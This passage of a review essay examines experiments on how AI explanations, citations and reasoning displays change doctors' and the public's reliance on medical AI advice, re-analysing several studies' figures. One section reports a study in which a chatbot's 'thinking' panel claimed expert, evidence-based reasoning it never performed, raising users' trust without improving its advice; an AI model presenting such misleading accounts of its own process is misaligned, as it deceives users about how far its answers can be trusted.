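In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, which produced 2,020 assessments. Each case came from a New England Journal of Medicine quiz and had a short description with one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years of medical experience, and they typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

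One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format. The first saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second saw a list of five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each. The third saw a step-by-step explanation that led to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the answer alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

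Part of the gain came simply from GPT-4 being right more often. Language models often answer better when they reason step by step, and GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right in that format, compared with 75% when it gave only an answer, a difference of one case in 20. If every radiologist copied that extra correct answer, and none would have found it alone, their accuracy would rise by five points, which is most of the 7.2-point gain.

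Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better than the answer alone (P = 0.016). They also analysed separately the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Accuracy on these was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the answer alone and 77.6% without AI. The step-by-step explanations had no significant effect here.

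The second check probably can't show whether any of the formats helps doctors catch errors. Its percentages appear to come from only eight of the 20 cases. For example, 89.6% is 172 correct answers out of 192, from 24 radiologists with eight cases each. The model was probably right on all eight, because the radiologists who saw the list got nearly all of them right, and that group usually followed the model's mistakes. If so, the check only compares how well each format gets doctors to accept correct advice.

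### How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis

Spitzer and colleagues also counted how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model, which tests their conclusion more directly. The ranges in the table cover cases where the model's explanation was correct and cases where it wasn't.

| | Answer alone | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first suggestion | 80% |
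| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |
| Correct diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. They followed 28 of 92 with step-by-step explanations and 34 of 120 with the answer alone, based on counts inferred from the percentages. They were somewhat more likely to follow correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning. This and the model's higher accuracy seem to explain most of the improvement.

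The quality of the reasoning also made little difference. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8% of the time if the step-by-step explanation was sound and 94.0% if it was faulty. This doesn't suggest that they were using the explanations to test the diagnoses. That isn't necessarily a failure, because a doctor who recognises the right diagnosis has no reason to reject it over a bad argument.

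The list of five did much worse. The model's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases. In three of those, the right diagnosis was second on the list, but radiologists still usually chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering other possibilities. The ranking probably matters too, since doctors who ignored the order would have picked the second item more often. Health agents that answer questions about symptoms with "possible causes, most likely first" use the same format.

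The radiologists rated the three formats as about equally helpful, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings wouldn't have noticed the problem with the list. GPT-4 by itself was more accurate than any group of radiologists. This version dates from early 2024, and current models would make fewer mistakes on these cases. It is unclear whether doctors would find the remaining mistakes easier or harder to spot.

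### An agent that shows doctors its sources

In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 wrote its explanations without calling any tools. The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues is closer to using a health agent. Their agent, CORA, plans a search of clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if it hasn't, for up to three rounds. It then gives the ten best passages to a language model, which answers the question and lists the passages it used.

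Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the agent's answer with the passages it cited and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. They then kept or changed their own answer.

The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of them, 37 improved and only one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The agent alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying its answers.

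The physicians' reliance on the agent varied greatly with how they rated the citations. The table covers the cases where the physician's first answer was right and the agent's was wrong, or the reverse.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
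| Agent wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were much more likely to accept the agent's advice, good or bad, when they thought a citation supported it. In 15 of 23 cases, they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that seemed to have a source.

Some of this is reasonable. Among the disagreements in the table, the agent was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when the physician saw support and in 50 of 75 (67%) when the physician saw none, so physicians should have given way more often when they saw support. But the size of the increase seems excessive. Physicians gave way in 108 of 144 cases with apparent support (75%) and in 19 of 75 without it (25%), a difference of 50 percentage points, compared with a 17-point difference in how often the agent was right.

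By the same calculation, the physicians relied too little on the agent when its citations looked weak, since it was still right in two thirds of those disagreements. They could not have known this, because nobody told them how accurate the agent was or whether their answers were correct.

These results don't show that citations *caused* the physicians to follow wrong advice, because every answer came with citations. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing the agent's answer. Those who already found the answer plausible may have read the passages more generously, and would probably have switched to it anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign good citations, merely relevant ones or none to both right and wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues propose such an experiment.

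The figures for wrong advice are also imprecise because they come from only 48 decisions. The true value for the 34.8% estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

The experiment also made checking unusually easy. Physicians had to rate every passage, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. Few people who use a health app would read the sources this carefully. Chanda and colleagues also used only questions for which the agent classified the evidence it found as sufficient. These made up 45.5% of the full set. They hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so the physicians couldn't defer to a source's reputation. A familiar name beside a passage might make a wrong answer more convincing.

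### How much a supportive citation should count

This experiment provides real numbers for the first section's formula. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. The researchers report that a majority saw a supportive citation for 80.2% of the answers, and that the agent was right on 92.9% of these and 65.8% of the others. These percentages give the following counts:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
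|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 143 | 11 | 154 |
| Not supported | 25 | 13 | 38 |
| Total | 168 | 24 | 192 |

The shares of correct and wrong answers that looked supported are therefore s1 = 143 ÷ 168 (85%) and s0 = 11 ÷ 24 (46%). The agent's accuracy (a) is 168 ÷ 192, or 87.5%. In the formula:

P(correct | looks supported) = (0.875 × 0.851) / (0.875 × 0.851 + 0.125 × 0.458) ≈ 93%

A physician who trusted the agent to the right extent would start at 87.5% confidence in its answer, go up about five points to 93% on seeing a supportive citation, and go down about 22 points to 66% if no citation seemed supportive. The display is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance, as in the invented example in the first section.

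The same values of s1 and s0 can be applied to agents that are more or less accurate:

| Agent's accuracy | Chance of being right if a citation looks supportive | Chance of being right if none does |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 52% |
| 87.5% | 93% | 66% |
| 95% | 97% | 84% |

When an agent is very accurate, even its answers without a supportive citation are usually right, so rejecting them all would discard many good ones. Checking them in another way would be better.

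These estimates are rough because s0 is based on only 24 wrong answers. Its true value could plausibly be between 28% and 65%, which would put the 93% between 90% and 96%. A more serious problem is that the ratings are the majority views of physicians who treat skin conditions. Patients would probably find it harder to tell a passage that proves the answer from one that is merely about the same disease. That would raise s0 and make a supportive-looking citation weaker evidence for them. Audits of cited sources suggest that patients would come across many passages that are about the right disease but don't prove the answer.

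### The same kinds of explanation for doctors and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI explanations on doctors and people without medical training. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who has long studied how clinicians respond to AI advice, co-wrote it. Nature Medicine published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures below are from the preprint.

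The 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some saw an explanation written by a language model.

An image classifier made the prediction and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for it, so the written explanation didn't describe how the classifier had reached its prediction. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." This sounded like a medical reason and was partly true of the mole.

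| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

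Written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They produced the best overall result only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted another 6.5 when it was wrong. The two effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 58% of the time.

The 7.7-point gain is an average, so it also gives every mistake equal weight. Someone who worries about a harmless mole may make an unnecessary appointment, but someone who dismisses a melanoma may die of it.

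People were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated the quality of each one. Written explanations helped persuade people of correct predictions even when the dermatologists gave those explanations low ratings. When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of looking at photographs of many different skin conditions and typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by about 21 percentage points. They gained the most from the bare prediction and the least from written explanations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the published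 study, that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but the preprint's data don't establish that the explanations made them less accurate.

Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice barely affected the physicians' accuracy, and concluded that medical expertise protected them. Expertise may well have helped, but the physicians' accuracy was also very low to begin with, and wrong advice can't reduce accuracy on a photograph that someone would have misdiagnosed anyway. Members of the public started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

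Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that expertise helps. But the measure has the same weakness, because it would also count people as deferential if they ignored the AI's wrong advice and made a different mistake.

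Written explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy with the explanations (r = 0.49) than without AI (r = 0.08). The benefit remained when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, but this experiment allowed neither.

### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

Experiments that predate current language models also suggest that doctors don't reliably catch bad advice. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told half the doctors that it came from an AI.

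Both groups did far worse when the advice was wrong, whoever they thought had given it. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, and only 28% and 17% got both right. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but this didn't significantly change how well they diagnosed.

Two years later, much of the same team tested whether marking the problem on the X-ray would help doctors, in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The marks improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency doctors by 5.7%. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which wasn't statistically significant. All the advice was correct, so the experiment shows only that marks help doctors see and accept a real finding.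 The same marks might have made wrong advice more convincing.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested explanations of wrong AI advice in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in JAMA in 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions.

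According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the study, a normal AI with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI, while a biased AI lowered it by 11.3. Explanations didn't reduce the harm from the biased predictions. The study tests whether explanations help clinicians catch errors more directly than most, because the researchers knew the model was biased and gave clinicians a chance to notice.

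In these older experiments, the "explanation" is usually a highlighted image. Highlighting can show which part of an image a model used without showing why it reached its conclusion, so the result may not apply to a log of tool calls. For example, if a log showed that the AI had used another patient's blood test, a clinician could recognise the error much more easily.

### What 45 studies found

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen of these measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two.

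The results for trust and related attitudes were just as mixed, with increases in four studies, decreases in three and no change in three. In two of the studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained wrong advice, which is what a useful explanation should do. But in three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers stop treating higher trust as the goal and test whether clinicians trust an AI when it deserves it.

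A count like this doesn't measure how large the effects were, and it gives a small study the same weight as a large one. The review's search ended in May 2025, before the experiments by Spitzer and Chanda appeared. Of its 45 studies, only three used large language models and only two took place in real clinical settings. It isn't clear whether clinicians would check more or less carefully at work than in an online experiment, where they have no patient to examine but also no other patients waiting.

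Other results suggest that explanations often add little once clinicians have the AI's prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. Only the first increase was significant.

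### More trust without more accuracy

Some studies distinguish the two effects that the diabetes agent's developers treated as one. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with help from an AI that gave reasons like a dermatologist's. They trusted the AI more and were more confident in their own diagnoses than when they had the same kind of support without explanations, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

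Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction*, tested an interface with a similar purpose to the diabetes agent. It shows a patient's risk of diabetes, the contributing factors and ways to reduce the risk. A chatbot answers questions about the prediction. The interface also compares the values the model associates with risk against ranges from the medical literature, and links to the sources.

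Thirty health professionals, 23 of them nurses, used the system for about 40 minutes each. Twenty-eight said the scientific evidence increased their trust. Their average trust rating rose from 3.37 after the first task to 3.88 after the last, in which they questioned the chatbot.

Samimi and colleagues say the evidence "calibrated" trust, which would mean it brought trust closer to what the system deserved. Their study couldn't show this, because they didn't measure whether participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones. They also had no comparison group without the evidence. The rise in ratings is hard to interpret because the last task used a different questionnaire. And they excluded people who barely used the chatbot, who may have found it least convincing.

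The participants' comments show that people can read the same citation very differently. One wrote that references show "with good confidence that it is not generated by the AI system in error," treating the presence of a citation as if it were a check. Another said that a reference doesn't make a paper robust, and wanted to read the source. The second participant would be much more likely to catch an error, but an average trust score can't distinguish between the two.

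Trust can also fall while reliance rises. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 telehealth providers to decide from a photograph and a list of symptoms whether patients had strep throat. For the first four patients, the providers had the Centor score, a simple checklist that doctors already use. For the next four, they saw predictions from a mock-up of an AI, along with similar photographs, the features behind each prediction or figures on the AI's accuracy.

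The providers agreed with the AI more often than with the Centor score and made more accurate predictions with it, yet they said they trusted it less and more often asked for an in-person test. All the AI's predictions were correct, so this caution led to unnecessary tests, but it would be sensible with a new and unproven tool. The study didn't include a version of the AI without explanations, so the providers' higher accuracy may have come entirely from the AI's predictions.

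### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If explanations don't reliably make doctors more critical, another option is to show them the AI's answer later. Zewe reports a proposal from the Nature Medicine study that users should first state their own diagnosis, and that the AI should then point out other conditions to consider. The idea is that users who have already thought about a case can compare the advice with their own diagnosis, so they are less likely to notice only the features that fit the advice.

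Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters when doctors and members of the public see an AI's advice. Half the participants made their own diagnosis, saw the advice and then decided again. The other half saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for both groups.

People seemed to defer to the AI more when they saw its advice before making their own judgement. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher, though this could be chance. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher. So even this group, which seemed to resist wrong advice, may have been more vulnerable to it when a fluent explanation came first.

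A 2015 trial cited by Spitzer and colleagues offers some evidence on the other side. Olga Kostopoulou and others gave family doctors diagnostic suggestions for simulated patients. The suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped little when they came afterwards. People who have committed to an answer may defend it even against good advice.

Deciding first might therefore help people keep their correct answers when the AI is wrong (a higher RSR) but make them less willing to change their wrong answers when the AI is right (a lower RAIR). Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI is right far more often than its users, making them decide first could lower their overall accuracy.

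Doctors can still be misled when they record their own answer before seeing the agent's. All the physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues did this, and they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed to have support.

A patient usually has no diagnosis to commit to, but could commit to facts. Before an agent shows the man with atrial fibrillation his stroke score, it could ask, "Have you ever had a stroke or a mini-stroke?" He would answer from memory, before reading a persuasive explanation of why his risk is low. If his answer conflicted with his record, the software could ask him about the difference before calculating anything. This would make better use of what he knows than asking him to guess his own risk, and the calculator would be more likely to receive the right input. None of these experiments tested this approach.

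## Experiments with patients and the public

Most people who use a health agent have no medical training, so they may react to its steps differently from doctors. Research on this began with symptom checkers, apps that ask about a person's symptoms and suggest a cause. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy people in the UK a three-minute video of a chatbot questioning someone with head pain.

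The chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of the arteries that needs prompt treatment. It then gave one of three explanations or no explanation.

| Explanation | What the chatbot told people about temporal arteritis | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Pain at the temples, scalp and jaw pointed to it | How |
| Social proof | 8,217 people with these symptoms had the same diagnosis | How |
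| Counterfactual | Without scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested migraine | Why |
| None | No reason | None |

A how-explanation describes how a system reached its answer, while a why-explanation gives the reason for that answer rather than another. Woodcock and colleagues expected why-explanations to suit the public better, because people usually explain things to each other that way. The ten commercial symptom checkers they looked at offered only how-explanations, usually a single sentence long.

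The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust for migraine (P = .65) and a marginal one for temporal arteritis (P = .09). Only about 90 to 95 people saw each combination of explanation and disease, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The group with no explanation also watched three minutes of relevant questions and read a description of the disease, which may have given them enough of an explanation.

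All the diagnoses were medically sound, so the experiment tested only whether explanations help people trust correct ones. Woodcock and colleagues write that a symptom checker's explanation should create enough trust for people to follow its advice. That goal is sensible for an accurate app, but an inaccurate app's explanations could also lead people to follow its advice.

Of the 195 participants who left a comment, 59 worried that the chatbot had overlooked something more serious. Their comments suggest that the explanations needed to rule out more serious conditions. None ruled out a stroke, for example.

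A list of tool calls is a how-explanation. Someone with high blood pressure who reads "Fetched lab results, calculated HOMA-IR" can see where a number came from, but not why the agent focused on insulin resistance rather than salt or a medicine.

Ordinary software could produce a why-explanation for a risk score by changing one input at a time and rerunning the calculator. The man with atrial fibrillation might then read, "Your score is 0. A past stroke or mini-stroke would make it 2, and the advice would change." The explanation would then include the fact that he remembers and the agent missed. Woodcock and colleagues didn't test anything like this. The one counterfactual they did test wasn't a clear success, because people reported understanding it less well for the rarer disease.

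### Trust before any steps appear

People already trust inaccurate health answers that don't show the steps behind them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the others, which physicians had labelled as high or low in accuracy.

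In the preprint *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average on every measure, but the differences weren't significant.

Those are only ratings, but people also act on advice that comes with almost no explanation. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022) had 494 US residents read about a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes. Participants decided whether he needed professional care or could look after himself, saw a mock symptom checker that always disagreed with them, and then decided again.

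Of the 494 participants, 384 (78%) switched to the app's advice, including 19 of the 34 who had been completely certain. The app gave only the name of a disease and one sentence of advice. Adding a picture of a doctor or an AI icon made no detectable difference.

The man had athlete's foot, so self-care was enough. The app gave correct advice to people who had started out wrong and overcautious advice to people who had started out right. Kopka and colleagues report that most people in both groups followed the advice. If the two groups followed it at about the same rate, roughly 78% of those who started out wrong switched to the correct answer (RAIR), and only about 22% of those who started out right kept theirs (RSR).

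This case exaggerates the danger, since seeing a doctor about athlete's foot does little harm and people might defend their own judgement more firmly if the stakes were higher. But it suggests that low trust isn't the main problem health apps need to solve. Most of these participants gave up a correct answer, so showing an agent's steps would be more useful if it helped people keep one.

### Advice that sounds right

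If people can't judge whether health advice is accurate, they must judge it in some other way. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested several possibilities with 1,502 US adults. Participants read conversations in which someone asked for health advice. The advice supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

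In two of the conversations, the advice was accurate, but it matched common expectations in one and went against them in the other. For example, someone with chest discomfort was told either to go to the emergency room or that a heart attack was unlikely in their case and they should treat acid reflux.

People rated the credibility of advice from a human nurse at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for an AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Advice that matched expectations scored 3.46, compared with 3.12 for advice that didn't, so matching expectations mattered about as much as coming from a human. Matching expectations made a difference of 0.48 points for chest discomfort, but only 0.20 for a question about diet and cholesterol.

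Some of this caution is reasonable, because an unnecessary trip to the emergency room is much better than an untreated heart attack. But the same habit doesn't protect people from wrong advice that fits what they already believe. Many parents have heard that they should keep a child awake after a bump to the head, so they would be unlikely to question a Google summary that repeats this advice when its sources don't support it.

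Landrum and colleagues suggest that surprising but correct advice may need more explanation, especially when the stakes are high. This is probably the best argument for showing steps to raise trust. A patient who is sure they need antibiotics might accept a correct "no" more readily after seeing the test result behind it. But the experiment included no explanations, and a convincing explanation could also make surprising advice more believable when it is wrong.

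People who were more sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.18). These users may need a display that exposes errors more than other users do, since they are probably less likely to take a doubtful answer to a doctor.

### Letting people ask questions

The diabetes agent describes its steps only when a user asks. A Penn State experiment provides some evidence that this kind of exchange can raise trust. *Exploring the Effects of Interactive Dialogue in Improving User Control* (2022) tested an anxiety-assessment chatbot with 152 people. One version let them choose which explanations to read by asking questions, another put its explanations on a static page, and a third gave none.

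According to Penn State's *Interactivity improves transparency, deepens trust of AI symptom checkers*, people found the interactive version more transparent and trustworthy than the other two. The interactive group also scored higher than the static group on a five-question quiz about how the chatbot assessed anxiety.

The quiz result is encouraging because people learned something as well as feeling better informed. But someone who understands that the chatbot adds up their answers could still miss that it recorded one of them incorrectly. An interactive display also helps only people who think of the right question, and the man with atrial fibrillation has no obvious reason to ask whether his score includes a mini-stroke.

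### When the first diagnosis is wrong

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) looked at what happens when an AI has to change its diagnosis. In the first experiment, 80 students played patients with abdominal pain over six simulated weeks. A simulated AI called MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. When the patients' symptoms got worse, it ordered more tests and correctly changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

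One group got no explanation. Another got an introduction to how MediBot works, with a warning that it starts from the most likely disease and can be wrong. The last group saw a weekly chart of how likely each disease was, with reasons for that week's decision.

The weekly explanations improved satisfaction around the time the diagnosis changed but had little effect before or after. The introduction didn't improve satisfaction during those weeks, even though it included a warning about this situation. By the end, both groups that received explanations had a better understanding of why MediBot had changed its diagnosis than the group that didn't.

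In a second experiment, pictures and examples combined with reasons raised satisfaction and trust more than written reasons alone. Again, the benefit came mostly while the diagnosis was changing.

It is hard to say whether patients should be more satisfied at that point. MediBot was making its best guess from the information it had, and a patient who understands this may come back for the next test instead of giving up. With a worse system, the same patient might wait too long to see a doctor. Alam and Mueller measured satisfaction and trust but didn't give participants the option to go elsewhere.

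A chart that includes coeliac disease from the start is more useful than a list of completed steps, because it addresses the worry Woodcock's participants had about other diseases and shows the patient that the first diagnosis is uncertain.

### Stated aims that don't change the advice

Chatbots also display text about what they intend to do. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested such text with 234 US adults. Each participant described a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them, and the chatbot replied to each description with a short suggestion.

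Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the suggestion. One group read that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and non-judgemental. The other read that it aimed to give expert guidance, for example by relying on evidence-based strategies and psychological studies.

The researchers used the same prompt to generate the suggestions in every group and a separate prompt to generate the text in the panel. The chatbot didn't look up any studies. The panel text gave users assurances about the advice but didn't affect how the model produced it.

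| Average rating | No thinking | Emotional support | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.6 |

Compared with no thinking, the expertise text significantly raised understanding and trust, and the emotional text significantly raised empathy and warmth. Cox and colleagues also describe the expertise version as seeming more competent. Some participants said this in comments, but the differences in competence ratings weren't significant.

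The ten-point increase in "understanding and trust" is also limited evidence of greater trust, because only one of the four statements in the score was about trusting the chatbot. The other three were about whether it understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. The group with no thinking text also had no five-second wait, so the pause could explain some of the difference.

Even so, the display fairly clearly made the chatbot seem better without improving its advice. One participant thought that the text "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but the suggestion drew only on what the model had learned in training.

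Labels of expertise don't always make an AI's advice more credible. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, advice from an AI described as a specially trained nurse was no more credible than ChatGPT's. The text in Cox's experiment may have been more persuasive because it referred to each person's own problem.

The panel could also backfire, as some participants expected detailed, personal advice after reading it and were disappointed by a short, generic suggestion. This gives health companies some reason not to promise too much, but it protects users only when they can tell that the advice is poor. Users can easily recognise a brief suggestion about sleep habits as generic, but they may not notice that a stroke score is wrong, because it looks as precise as a correct one.

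### Who opens the sources

Links to sources give people something to check. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) measured how often people use them. Fifty-seven people in the UK and EU went through a scripted conversation with an agent about coffee and heart health. Each of the agent's three answers linked to two pages, one that looked like a scientific journal and one that looked like a popular blog. One answer contained a false statement, but the linked pages were accurate.

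Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Thirty-eight of the 57 (67%) hadn't opened any links and had only the agent's answer to rely on, so at most a third could have found and understood the correction.

Trust was nonetheless above the midpoint of the scale. One participant was satisfied because the agent "also pasted source links", but "did not double check it". Others said they used chatbots to get all the information in one place.

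Degachi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which people who clicked on links relied on an AI more appropriately and answered more accurately. Degachi's team didn't find a similar benefit, though with only 19 people who clicked, they could easily have missed one. But people who click may be more careful to begin with, so Kim's result doesn't show that getting others to click would help them as much.

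People also have to interpret what they read. One participant read a correct list of caffeine's side effects, which included headache and fatigue, reasoned that these could cause dizziness, and got the question wrong. Another relied on the agent's false claim that risk rises above 600 mg of caffeine, decided that 500 mg was close enough, and happened to answer correctly. So when a question requires some reasoning, agreement with the agent only roughly measures reliance on it.

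The researchers also wanted to know how this depends on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. In a 2015 survey they cite, 47% of people in eight EU countries had inadequate health literacy. Their own questionnaire asked people how easy they find tasks such as using information from a doctor to make decisions, so it partly measures confidence.

Half the participants talked to a friendly agent that used jokes and emojis, and half to a scientific one that used statistics and technical language. People with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific agent, while those with high health literacy opened more with the friendly one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that people with low literacy found the technical language difficult and turned to the sources for help. If so, making an agent easier to understand could lead some people to check its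 sources less.

The evidence for this tradeoff is weak. Only 17 people were in the low-literacy group, split between the two agents, and the statistical model had 17 predictors for 57 people. A few unusual people could also have produced the pattern, since four participants loaded source pages more than 20 times each and made at least 41% of the about 203 page views.

High health literacy didn't seem to make people more suspicious either. The high-literacy group saw the least risk in using the agent, whichever style it used, even though a third of the agent's answers were wrong. People who know how to use health information may not benefit much from that skill if they see no reason to look for the information.

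An app could make checking easier by showing the relevant passage beside each statement, so that people didn't have to leave the conversation. Chanda and colleagues gave physicians such highlighted passages and required them to rate each one, but even then, when physicians switched to a wrong answer, a citation often appeared to support it. Patients would be more likely to read a passage than to open a link, but they would still have to judge whether it supported the advice.

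### Warnings that lower trust

Most of the displays described so far were meant to raise trust, but Zhou and colleagues tried to lower it in an experiment with 500 US adults. The comparison group saw only the usual line "AI can make mistakes" below some sample health conversations. The other participants first went through a set of cards about the risks of language models. Each card had an example conversation and an explanation of what might be wrong with the answer.

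These cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). Cards about risks specific to health reduced it more than cards about general risks. Some participants also saw an explanation of how language models work, including that they generate text from probabilities and often can't trace where a claim came from. The explanation had no significant additional effect (P = .071). Similarly, the general introduction to MediBot had little effect on satisfaction at the time.

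Zhou and colleagues expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health questions. Confidence didn't change significantly (3.97 without the cards and 3.85 with them). Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

Higher confidence might not have been a good sign anyway, because becoming less sure is probably an improvement for someone who is confidently wrong about what an AI can do. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards brought these people closer to the better-informed participants.

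The experiment can't show whether anyone's decisions improved, because participants didn't have to accept or reject specific advice. A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it may help people reject wrong advice (RSR) only by making them less likely to accept right advice (RAIR). The comparison group read nothing in place of the cards, rather than neutral text that took as long to read. Some of the drop in trust could also reflect participants guessing what the researchers wanted to hear.

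A warning about a specific answer could be more useful. A checklist entry such as "Recent blood pressure reading: not found" would lower trust only in answers that lacked the reading, and the user would know what to do next.

### Testing a real log with patients

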